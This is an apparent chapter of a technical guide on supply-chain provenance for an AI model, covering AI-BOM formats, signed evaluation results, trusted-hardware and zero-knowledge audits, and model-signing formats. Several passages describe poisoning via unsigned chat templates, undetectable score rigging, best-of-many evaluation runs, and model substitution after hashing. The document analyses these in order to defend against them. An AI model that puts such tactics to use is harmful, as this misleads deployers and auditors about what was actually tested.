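An ordinary SBOM contains little information about the weights, which at 16 GB are the largest part of the triage image. CISA's rules allow authors to leave out files that are not code, and the weights may qualify. The training data are a bigger problem. They shaped the weights but are not in the image, so no scan of the image can find them.

An AI-BOM extends the list to models and datasets. CycloneDX has supported this since version 1.5 under the name ML-BOM, and OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* appeared in March 2026. A shortened one for the triage model could look like this:

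```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "triage-8b",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7ac390...51de" }],
    "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "base model",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e41d88...2f60" }]
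    }] },
    "modelCard": {
      "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "triage-data" }] },
      "considerations": { "useCases": ["Sorting messages by urgency"] }
    }
  } },
  "components": [{
    "bom-ref": "triage-data",
    "type": "data",
    "name": "Fine-tuning messages",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c0587b...a94f" }]
  }]
}
```

The pedigree names the model the team started from, and the model card points to a separate entry for the dataset. The card also has fields for the model's architecture, inputs, outputs, test results with confidence intervals, known limitations, ethical risks and environmental impact.

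The team chose to include the digests in this example. The full example for a speech model in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* has none. It identifies the training data by a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT", and the base model by name and version number. Whoever controls that web address could replace the dataset, and the AI-BOM would still look right. A team that copied and signed this example would have a valid signature on a list that doesn't identify any item exactly.

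Digests also matter when one repository holds several forms of a model. OWASP CycloneDX's guide uses the example of Qwen3-8B, whose repository has four compressed versions in separate files. An entry for the repository covers all four, so the guide shows how to declare each file as its own component.

SPDX added AI and Dataset profiles in version 3. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists fields that include model type, hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training), training information, limitations and energy use. The Dataset profile covers how the data were prepared, what they contain and how to get them. Most of the model fields are optional, but SPDX's *AI* requires exactly one concluded licence for each model, meaning the licence that the SPDX document's author believes applies. A document could therefore meet the licence rule and leave every field about training empty.

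### Official minimum elements

The first joint government list for AI came out on 12 May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries and working with the European Commission, set out 50 elements in seven groups:

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, signature, tool, time, generation context |
| System | 9 | Components, data flow, intended application area |
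| Models | 13 | Producer, digest, architecture, training methods, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Digest, provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Controls in place, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, operational measures such as uptime |

The list is voluntary and supplements the elements for ordinary software. CISA's July document, which covers all software, adds nothing specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 text.

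Two of the definitions are loose. The model's digest can be taken from the weights, the model file "or other model related artifacts", so a producer could satisfy the definition with the digest of a small configuration file. The performance group covers robustness against attack and things like response time but has no element for accuracy, so the triage team's 918 out of 1,000 would have to go into a linked model card. The working group considered an element for how autonomously a system acts but left it out, partly because countries may deal with that through safety rules.

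India's CERT-In (2025) had already issued guidelines in July 2025 that cover AI-BOMs as well as software and recommend that everyone who supplies software to the government provide a complete SBOM. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and, as Bisi summarises it, requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM that covers at least the direct dependencies and to show it to the authorities on request. That rule concerns software components, so an SBOM could meet it without listing a model's training data.

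### Computed, observed and declared fields

An AI-BOM uses the same format, under the same signature, to state the digest of a model's weights and whether the team had permission to use its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can recompute the digest in seconds, but they can't determine from the weights whether the team had that permission.

| Field for the triage model | Where the value comes from | Who could catch an error |
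|---|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | Computed from the file | Anyone with the weights |
| Number of parameters | Read from the file | Anyone with the weights |
| Digest of the dataset | Computed from the data | Anyone with the data |
| That training used this dataset | Observed during the run, or declared | Whoever ran or watched the training |
| Number of passes over the data | Observed during the run, or declared | Whoever ran or watched the training |
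| Where the data came from | Declared | The original supplier |
| Licence | Declared | The rights holders |
| Intended use | Declared | Nobody, since it is the producer's decision |

Much of an AI-BOM is the producer's own declaration. Of the ten elements in the G7's dataset group, a reader who has the data can fully recompute only the digest and the statistical properties. The reader could partly check the description of the contents and their sensitivity by looking through the data, but has to rely on the producer for the rest.

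Automation can hide the difference between measured and declared values. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, the documentation of a commercial product, says that the product fills in AI-BOM fields automatically when a user registers a model. For a model that the user trained with JFrog's tools, some values come from the training job's logs. For a model package from elsewhere, they can come from its Hugging Face model card, which the model's publisher wrote by hand, so the software only copies a declaration. Users can also edit the licence and dataset name of their own models. The exported file lists all these values together, so a deployer can't tell which ones a machine measured.

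A better AI-BOM would mark each value as computed, observed or declared, and name the observer. This would help most with the middle rows of the table, because only someone present during training, usually the producer, can vouch for them.

### AIBoMGen: a platform that watches the training

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has a third party write the AI-BOM instead of the developer. The open-source prototype, built at Ghent University and the research institute imec, trains the model itself and signs the AI-BOM.

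A developer sends the platform a dataset, a model definition and settings such as the number of epochs (passes over the data). A worker program then does the rest:

1. It downloads the inputs into an isolated container.
2. It trains the model with a fixed procedure and records the settings, the container image and the computing resources.
3. It hashes the inputs and the outputs, including the trained model, the logs and the metrics.
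4. It writes these digests into a signed in-toto link.
5. It generates a CycloneDX AI-BOM that refers to the link, signs it and stores everything.

Anyone with the platform's public key can later check both signatures and compare a file with its recorded digest.

The bill of materials is reliable mainly because the developer can't run any code on the platform. If developers could supply a training script, it could ignore the dataset that the platform had hashed and load another from the internet, even if the signing key were out of reach, as it is on a level 3 build platform. AIBoMGen prevents this by loading the dataset with its own code.

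This approach limits flexibility. The prototype handles only classification and regression with TensorFlow, on tables and images, so the triage team could not fine-tune its language model with it. Each new framework or script needs vetting before use. The alternative is trusted hardware, which several other projects use. The researchers rejected it for now because it ties the system to particular processors and has a history of leaks.

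Signing cost almost nothing in their tests, which ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card:

| Epochs | Training time (seconds) | Time to generate the AI-BOM (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 23.9 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 58.5 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 114.7 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 230.8 | 0.38 |

The overhead falls from about 3% of the shortest run to under 0.2% of the longest. This decline isn't very informative, because hashing time depends on file size, and training for more epochs doesn't make the files larger. The researchers also varied model and dataset size, but report only the AI-BOM's storage, which was very small. Even so, the overhead is probably small. At 1 GB per second, hashing the triage team's base model and finished weights would take about 32 seconds, while training takes hours.

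The security evaluation is weaker. The paper reports that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to any artifact, which is what one would expect from comparing digests, but gives no number of attacks tried or caught. Most of the evaluation is an analysis of possible attacks:

| Attack | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code in an uploaded model file | Safe loading mode, isolated container | A way around the safe mode |
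| Uploading bad data | Checks on structure and format | Poisoned data in a valid format |
| Interfering with the training | Read-only containers with few privileges | An escape from the container, or a flaw in the platform's own code |
| Changing the results afterwards | Digests and signatures | Theft of the signing key |
| Using someone else's account | Login through Microsoft's Azure | No alerts for suspicious activity |

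A user of the AI-BOM has to trust the platform's operator completely. One key pair signs everything, so anyone who stole the private key could produce a convincing AI-BOM for a model the platform had never trained. The prototype doesn't use Sigstore or a public log, so outsiders would have no list of genuine AI-BOMs to compare it with. The researchers leave both for future work, and also suggest recording digests of the platform's own code so that readers can see which version did the monitoring.

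The platform is neutral only if its operator has no stake in the model. The researchers imagine a consumer protection agency running it. A company that ran the same software on its own servers would get tidy, consistent records, but it would still be vouching for its own model.

The platform can inspect the bytes it receives but not how the developer got them. Its signature protects a statement about consent in the AI-BOM from later editing, whether or not the statement is true. Vandendriessche and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the AI-BOM can record data consent and licensing as "explicit, verifiable fields".

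### TAIBOM: signed links between separate parties

Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and run it, and no single platform can monitor them all. Safronov and colleagues at the University of Oxford and NquiringMinds designed the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) for this situation. Each party signs a record of its own part. A "data pack" groups the records for individual datasets, and a record of the trained system combines the data pack with the training code. The weights link back to that record, and the system that users run links back to the weights, their configuration and the inference code. Every record contains digests, so a reader can follow these links from a running model to its data.

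If someone finds a flaw in a library that the triage team used only for training, searching the image's SBOM finds nothing because the library isn't in the image. TAIBOM also attaches an SBOM to the training code, and searching that one would lead to every model trained with the library.

But the link between the data pack and the weights is a declaration signed by whoever trained the model. Nobody observes the training, so a trainer who used an extra dataset can leave it out of the declaration. AIBoMGen gives stronger evidence, but for a much narrower set of models.

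The paper compares TAIBOM with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards on four tasks and rates TAIBOM highest on all of them. TAIBOM's designers compared features without running experiments, and the comparison is a little unfair to the other formats. The paper says that CycloneDX has no systematic way to tie datasets to specific models, but the CycloneDX model card has a field for this. TAIBOM does have an advantage in requiring digests and signatures, which are optional in CycloneDX. The paper also lists detection of poisoned data as a benefit, but a digest reveals only changes made after it was computed.

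For datasets that can reach a petabyte or more, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the data to save time, but this would give up most of the protection. If the signer hashes a random 1% of the blocks and an attacker changes one block, the change goes undetected 99% of the time. Even with 100 changed blocks, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Hashing everything is practical. At 1 GB per second per machine, a petabyte takes one machine nearly 12 days but a thousand machines about 17 minutes, and the signer then needs only one signature over the list of digests.

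TAIBOM doesn't yet have a way to withdraw a record. If a supplier discovers that one of its datasets is contaminated, the links show which models depend on it, but the signatures on those models stay valid.

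## Signed evaluation results: how a model scored

Anyone with the triage image can recompute its digest, and a scanner can regenerate most of its SBOM. But the score of 918 comes from one run on one machine, with questions that outsiders may never see, so the deployer depends on the attestation for what the test consisted of as well as for the result.

### From a test run to a signature

The workflow release.yml can produce the attestation in five steps:

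1. A job downloads the image by digest and starts the inference server.
2. An evaluation harness, the program that runs the test, sends the server the 1,000 questions and saves every answer in a log.
3. A grader marks each answer. Simple code can mark multiple-choice answers, but free text usually needs a person or a second language model, the judge.
4. The harness writes the total to a file, eval.json, along with the digests of everything it used.
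5. A separate job signs eval.json with `cosign attest`. Only this job has permission to request an OIDC token.

The separate signing job copies the design of a level 3 build, but it protects a score less well than an image. A swapped image would not match its digest, but nothing in the image would reveal that someone had changed the score from 905 to 918. The signing job can catch a false total by recounting the marks in the log, but this does not detect a false log.

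The job should also sign the score before comparing it with the 91.5% threshold. If it signs only passing scores, a failed run leaves no attestation.

An 8-billion-parameter model runs best on a graphics processor (GPU), and many teams keep their GPUs outside the CI service. If the test runs on a team's own server and a GitHub-hosted job signs the result, the certificate's runner field will contain "github-hosted", which describes only the machine that signed the result.

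### The test-result predicate

in-toto has a predicate type for tests, still at version 0.1 in Xygeni's list. The Go code that in-toto generates for it has six fields:

| Field | What it holds | Value for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| `result` | The overall outcome | PASSED |
| `configuration` | References to the files that set up the test, which can include digests | release.yml and the question file |
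| `url` | A link to more information | The page of the CI run |
| `passedTests` | Names of tests that passed | "accuracy" |
| `warnedTests` | Names of tests that passed with a warning | Empty |
| `failedTests` | Names of tests that failed | Empty |

The documentation of autogov, an attestation tool, lists PASSED, WARNED and FAILED as the possible results. This format works well for ordinary software tests, which have names and either pass or fail. It has no field for a score, the number of questions or the marking method, so a model that scored 918 and one that scored 999 would get the same predicate.

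A team could list every question as a test, with 918 names under `passedTests` and 82 under `failedTests`. The deployer could then count them, but would have to guess why a run with 82 failures passed overall.

### Formats that projects have built for themselves

There seems to be no generally agreed predicate type for AI evaluations. The in-toto maintainers accept proposals for new types, but the vetted types in common use do not include one for this purpose. Sharif (2026) proposed a chain of signed records to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, in the draft *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. The chain covers training data, weights, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), deployment and individual answers, but not evaluation. The draft was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

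Some products have their own formats. Akka's *Signed evidence* describes one for red-team runs, in which a program attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses. Each run produces a Statement in a DSSE envelope, signed with the key that the team uses for its releases. It records:

- the experiment's name and identifier
- the dataset's identifier and version
- the target's build identifier and model name
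- the styles of attack
- the identifier and version of each evaluator, and the version of each rubric (marking guide)
- a hash of the final report

The envelope also carries the outcome of every attempt, so the team cannot drop successful attacks from a signed run unnoticed. But most of these fields are names and versions, which would still match if someone replaced the model behind them. Akka's documentation calls the record "proof the run happened", which is too strong because the team under test holds the signing key.

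Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, puts a "verified" badge on some scores. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the badge means that the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source harness, and that the result has a valid token as evidence. A score without the badge needs only a dataset, a task and a number. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that collects published scores, uses "verified" differently. According to its *Get a verified checkmark*, a verified result is one that an organisation submitted through its own account. This confirms who submitted the score, but not whether anyone ran the test.

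### A sufficient predicate for the triage model

A predicate that described the triage test fully could look like this, again with shortened digests:

```json
{
  "model": {
    "weights": "7ac390...51de",
    "tokenizer": "d1804b...9c36",
    "chatTemplate": "38fe72...b015",
    "systemPrompt": "f95a10...2ce7",
    "precision": "16-bit"
  },
  "dataset": { "digest": "a6290d...74f8", "questions": 1000 },
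  "harness": { "gitCommit": "5b1e07...c93a", "container": "0be463...d812" },
  "judge": { "weights": "91c7e5...06ab", "rubric": "4d38f2...e951" },
  "sampling": {
    "temperature": 0.7, "topP": 0.95, "maxTokens": 512,
    "seeds": [11], "answersPerQuestion": 1
  },
  "result": {
    "correct": 918, "incorrect": 79, "unreadable": 3,
    "requiredPercent": 91.5
  },
  "run": { "number": 3, "previousResult": "c20b6f...8a4d" },
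  "rawLog": "e7f519...30bc"
}
```

The tokenizer splits text into the units the model processes, and the chat template wraps each message in the layout the model learned in training. Both are small files that affect the answers and that people edit freely. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), teams often sign only the weights or the container and then change or add templates afterwards. The attack in the paper worked despite valid signatures because of this gap.

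The judge needs a digest because the score depends on both the judge and the model. Automated evaluations often use a language model as the grader, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Suppose the triage model answers 900 questions correctly, and the judge accepts all of those answers and one in five of the wrong ones. The score would be 920, which passes. If the judge accepted no wrong answers, the score would be 900, which fails.

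The number of unreadable answers matters because the rule for marking them can change a score by several points. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at 51.4%. Excluding the answers that their software could not parse raised it to 57.4%.

Published scores usually omit the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters each answer. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the output limit. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score, the outside evaluators supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did. A predicate with required fields would at least let a program detect the omission.

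A deployer can use the raw log to re-score the saved answers without rerunning the model. The log also contains the questions, so a team with a private test would publish only the log's digest and show the log itself to an auditor.

With all these fields, a valid signature shows that release.yml reported 918 correct answers for the weights, questions and settings with these digests. It does not show that the harness loaded those files, since a harness could be written to hash one model and test another. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, a 2026 position paper by Keita and Homan, makes the same point about in-toto and Sigstore, which tie a file to a build process but not a number to the computation that produced it.

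Even if the harness reports every field accurately, the deployer can still draw the wrong conclusion in at least four ways.

### Ten tries at one threshold

The 918 comes from a sample of the questions that the team could have asked. The standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.918 × 0.082 / 1000) ≈ 0.0087

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on each side, or about 1.7 points. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 90.1% to 93.5%, a range that includes values below the threshold. To tell 91.8% from 91.5% with the same confidence, the team would need about 32,000 questions.

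Now suppose that the true accuracy is only 90%. The model passes if it happens to get 915 or more right, and the binomial distribution puts the chance of that at about 6%. If the team runs the test ten times with fresh questions and publishes the best result, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.061)¹⁰ ≈ 0.47

| True accuracy | Chance that one run passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
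| 89% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 6% | 47% |
| 91% | 31% | 98% |
| 92% | 74% | Almost 100% |

A deployer who knew about the ten runs could require the best of them to reach 924. A model with 90% accuracy would then again pass only about 5% of the time, and the triage model's 918 would fail.

These figures assume independent runs. Repeating the test with the same questions and the same weights raises the best score much less, since most answers stay the same. If the model always gets 850 of the questions right and 50 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100, its average is still 900. But it would reach 915 in only about 0.2% of runs, and in at least one of ten runs less than 2% of the time. Teams gain more by changing something between runs, such as the prompt, the judge or the training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and keeping whichever version scored best. This can be done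 without dishonesty, since people ordinarily improve models this way, but it becomes misleading when teams use the same 1,000 questions both to choose the version and to certify it.

### Questions the model has already seen

If some of the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions were, and the model got all 200 right. It would then have got 718 of the other 800 right, or 89.8%, and would have failed if tested only on those.

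This often happens by accident. Keita and Homan cite a survey that found this kind of leakage and related errors in 294 published papers across 17 scientific fields. The triage team fine-tuned its model on its own messages, so duplicates are likely if it drew the test questions from the same inbox. The base model is another risk, because the team may not know what its developer trained it on.

### A different system in production

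The score applies only to one combination of weights, template, prompt and precision. An operator who changes the system prompt or runs a compressed copy of the weights has a different system. Schnabl and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 51.4% on MMLU at 4-bit precision and 58.9% at 16-bit. The two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in, so compression may not explain the whole gap. The triage model would miss its threshold if it lost even half a point in this way.

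The same mistake can happen inside the pipeline. Many teams save time by reusing earlier results when nothing relevant has changed, which requires a correct list of what is relevant. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) examined 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a step only if its declared inputs have changed. The study replayed 38,083 changes to these projects, and in 3.3% of them DVC would have reused a result even though the code or configuration behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Evaluation steps were the worst affected, with 4.9% of reused results out of date, compared with 2.8% for training.

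One of the projects is the model that estimates house values for the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois. In January 2024 a developer corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of keeping them at 1 or above. The script was not a declared input, so DVC would have kept the old, wrong statistics, and a signature on them would have verified. The office added its scripts to the declared inputs that August, and the researchers found no stale results in the 141 changes that followed.

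In a hand check of 40 flagged cases, 36 had a real undeclared input, but the change plausibly affected the output in only 14, so most stale evidence is harmless. That may be why nobody notices the rest. Automatically declaring every file that a script imports as an input cut the share of affected changes from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Rerunning a test as small as the triage team's for every release is even simpler.

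### The wrong test

A score can be accurate and current but still not measure what a buyer cares about. The triage model sorts messages by urgency, and a hospital that buys it cares most about the urgent ones. If 50 of the 1,000 test messages are urgent, the model could miss 40 of them, make 42 mistakes on the rest and still score 918.

Reuel and colleagues argue that reporting only a model, a benchmark and a score hides this kind of structure. They trace each published result through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to one benchmark, one subset of its questions and one scoring rule. A triage predicate built this way would give separate results for urgent and routine messages, but it would not show whether the messages resemble the ones the hospital receives.

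### What better records would fix

| Problem | Would a fuller predicate help? | Would a log of every run help? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | A little, since the team fills in the run number itself | Yes, for every run that the log covers |
| Questions in the training data | Partly, if the training data have digests too | No |
| A different system in production | Yes, if the deployer compares the digests | No |
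| An irrelevant test | Partly, through separate scores and a copy of the questions | No |

A log of runs works only if the team can't choose what goes into it. Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a program that observes an experiment and sends a record to a separate service for signing, so the researcher never holds the key. The service records every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and the signed result includes the number of runs and how many the researcher kept. The triage team could get some of the same protection by having release.yml sign a short "run 3 has started" statement before each test and archive it publicly, so that a start without a result would look suspicious.

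Neither method covers tests run outside the log, such as on a developer's laptop. The team could try versions there until one passes, then record a single successful run. Testing on new questions from someone else would reveal this, because a version that passed the old questions by luck has no advantage on new ones.

Another weakness of K-Veritas for this purpose is that, to protect private data, it never reads the dataset. Keita and Homan also don't require a digest of the dataset, so the record would show how many runs took place but not that they used the same 1,000 questions. The program also checks for computing activity that fits the claimed work, and its designers argue that an elaborate fake would take almost as many resources as real research. That may be true of training, but a rigged evaluation can run the real model on the real questions and change only the marking, which takes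 the same resources as an honest evaluation.

Comparing the digests of whole files does not help find evaluation questions in the training data, because one extra line changes a file's digest. Sharif's draft hashes each training document separately and puts the hashes in a Merkle tree, so a developer can prove that one document was in the training data without revealing the others. The deployer needs proof that a question was absent. If the tree were sorted, the developer could provide this by showing the two adjacent hashes between which the missing hash would fall. But this proof would miss a copy of the question with one comma moved, which has a different hash, and the developer decides which documents go into the tree.

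Digests can show whether the deployer has the tested system, but a program has to compare them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine faults and manipulations on a release gate, the step that decides whether a model may ship. A gate that checked only for signed, passing results stopped three. It accepted results for an old dataset, results from a different deployment and results signed by the model's own developers. A gate that also checked the signer, the digests, the age of the evidence and the intended use stopped eight. Neither gate stopped a change to an undeclared input.

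### Running the test inside trusted hardware

None of these records shows that the reported computation took place. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge address this by running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the chip's maker vouches for the program that ran. Their design is for a model developer and an auditor who don't trust each other, where the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret.

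1. The TEE starts from a public software image and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that contains the key and a measurement of the image.
2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. Then the developer encrypts the weights for that key, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the marking code.
3. Inside the TEE, the software decrypts and hashes everything. It then runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can alter the measurements.
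4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the digests of the weights, the questions and the marking code, and the TEE publishes the statement in a log.
5. Later, users can send their own prompts to a model in another TEE. It refuses to start unless the weights match the log, and it returns each answer with a signed link to the audited score.

Steps 3 and 4 rule out a harness that hashes one model and tests another, as long as the public image is sound. Step 5 deals with a substituted model in production, which a score signed in CI can't do. The auditor must also encrypt the questions again for each new TEE, so an independent auditor can count the runs. A team that audits itself, like the triage team, has no outsider counting its runs and could leave failures out of the log.

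The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4-bit precision in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, and compared it with three ordinary setups:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
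| 4 cores without a TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| 8 cores without a TEE, same hourly price as the first | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU without a TEE, 16-bit precision | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

With 500 prompts, each accuracy is uncertain by about 4.4 points either way, so the differences among the first three rows could be chance.

The paper's introduction says inference in the TEE costs 2.2 times as much as on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. The measurements support the first figure, but the second is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The amounts are still small. If the triage model wrote 300 tokens for each of its 1,000 answers, the test would cost about $17 in the TEE and 36 cents on the GPU. Time is the larger obstacle, since the test would take about 45 hours in the TEE and 25 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues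 expected GPUs with built-in TEE support to reduce the overhead to about five times, but did not test this.

The design's treatment of compressed models is a weak point. Because the prototype's memory was limited, a developer may have the compressed version of a model audited and deploy the full one. The TEE certifies that the compressed version came from the full one, and the researchers treat the audit as a valid approximation. That approximation can be rough. In their own results, the full model scored 7.5 points higher than the compressed one on MMLU, but it could do worse on a safety test.

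The deployer also has to trust the hardware's maker, here Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack TEEs. The measurement covers only what the designers chose to include. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a broader measurement for a government agency that scores applications with AI. The processor measures the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the runtime software. An independent verifier compares these measurements with a list that the agency signed and logged when it adopted the policy, so the agency can't rewrite its rules after seeing the results.

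### Proofs without special hardware

A zkSNARK can replace the trusted chip with cryptography. It is a short proof that a computation gave a certain result, which anyone can check quickly without learning the secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies these proofs to evaluations. The paper's software turns the model into a list of arithmetic constraints, then proves for each test question that a model with a given weight hash produced the answer. A bundle of these proofs supports the score and keeps the weights private. Users can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the same model.

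Checking a proof took at most a few seconds in the tests, but making one was slow. For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB key. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes. The triage model has 32,000 times as many parameters, so if the time grew in proportion, one token would take nearly three years, although proofs for different tokens can be made in parallel.

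Faster proof systems for language models were already appearing in 2024, but the later evaluation designs described above use TEEs, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still considered the zkSNARK approach orders of magnitude slower. Both methods currently use elliptic curves, so the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December may affect them.

Neither method shows whether the questions were new to the model or worth asking. South and colleagues write that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Both methods are mainly for developers who keep their weights secret. The triage team ships its weights inside the image, so a deployer can run its own test for 36 cents of GPU time, using recent messages that cannot have been in the model's training data and counting the urgent ones it misses separately.

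## Signing model weights

The signature on the triage image covers the weights because the weights are inside the image. Many teams store weights separately so that they can update the server without moving 16 GB, or let several servers share one copy. *Sign Your Weights* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes how a team can then verify the image while its start-up script loads the downloaded weights without checking them.

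| Where the weights are | Does the server image's signature cover them? | What the deployer should check |
|---|---|---|
| In a layer of the server image | Yes | The image's signature |
| In a separate registry artifact | No | The artifact's own signature |
| On storage that the server mounts | No | A signature over the model's files |
| On a hub or in a bucket, downloaded at start-up | No | A signature over the model's files, after the download |

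An image's signature can also indirectly protect weights stored outside the image. The signature covers the start-up script, which can contain the expected digest and reject any weights that don't match it. The team then has to build a new image for each new version of the model. If the model itself is signed, the server can instead accept any version that release.yml has signed.

### Why models need their own format

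Existing tools can partly handle signing a list of files, but a model is awkward to sign either as one file or as many. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) discusses both options.

If the triage team signs the whole model as one archive, changing one line of the configuration means distributing all 16 GB again, and a user who needs only the tokenizer has to download everything to check it. Hubs also limit file size. In April 2025 Hugging Face recommended pieces of about 20 GB and accepted at most 50 GB, so a 1.4 TB model needed at least 28 files.

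If a team signs each file separately, an attacker could combine the tokenizer from version 1.0 with the weights from version 1.1. Every signature would verify, even though the team never released that combination.

Model repositories also often hold the same weights in several file formats. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that putting the signature inside the model file would mean changing each of these formats, and new ones keep appearing. In its paper, the coalition therefore recommends storing one signature in a separate file and having it cover a list of all the files and their digests.

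A program can hash a file of any size piece by piece, and the main model-signing library hashes 1 MB at a time by default, according to its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. Red Hat's further reason, that checking a single large signature requires loading the entire model into memory, is therefore wrong.

### How OMS signs a model

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for this kind of signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as independent of any particular tool or model format. The reference library is called model-signing, and the triage team could use it like this:

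```
model_signing sign sigstore ./triage-8b \
  --signature model.sig --identity_token "$TOKEN"

model_signing verify sigstore ./triage-8b \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "$WORKFLOW" --identity_provider "$ISSUER"
```

The token matters in CI because the tool otherwise opens a browser and waits for a person to log in. The first command then does the following:

1. It lists the files in the model's directory, leaving out files that belong to git. By default it stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, which could point to a file outside the model.
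2. It hashes each file with SHA-256, or each 1 GB piece of a file if the team asks for that.
3. It puts the names and digests in a fixed order. This list is the manifest.
4. It hashes the digests together into one root digest, which identifies the whole model.
5. It writes the manifest and the root digest into an in-toto Statement and wraps that in a DSSE envelope.
6. It signs the envelope and saves the result as a Sigstore bundle, here model.sig.

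If *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the digests in the manifest, in order, and ‖ means joining them end to end, the root digest is

root = SHA-256(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ … ‖ *d*ₙ)

For the triage model, the Statement would look like this, with shortened digests and type names:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "triage-8b",
      "digest": { "sha256": "b3e916...40fa" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
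  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes", "model.sig"]
    },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "38fe72...b015" },
      { "name": "config.json",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "5fc2a8...d317" },
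      { "name": "model.safetensors",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "7ac390...51de" },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "d1804b...9c36" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The in-toto Statement has the whole model as its subject and lists the model's files in its predicate. Some documentation, including the project page of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes an older layout in which each file was a separate subject. The change is an improvement because in-toto matches subjects by digest alone, so a general-purpose verifier could have accepted the old Statement for a directory in which only the tokenizer was genuine.

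In step 6, the team can sign with Sigstore's keyless signing, a certificate from a company's own authority, a self-signed certificate or a plain key. It can also keep the key on a hardware device. The signature file has the same format in each case, but only keyless signing adds an entry to Sigstore's public log. The hardware option accepts only elliptic-curve keys, and Sigstore uses an elliptic curve by default, so the doubts raised in December about P-256 also apply to model signatures.

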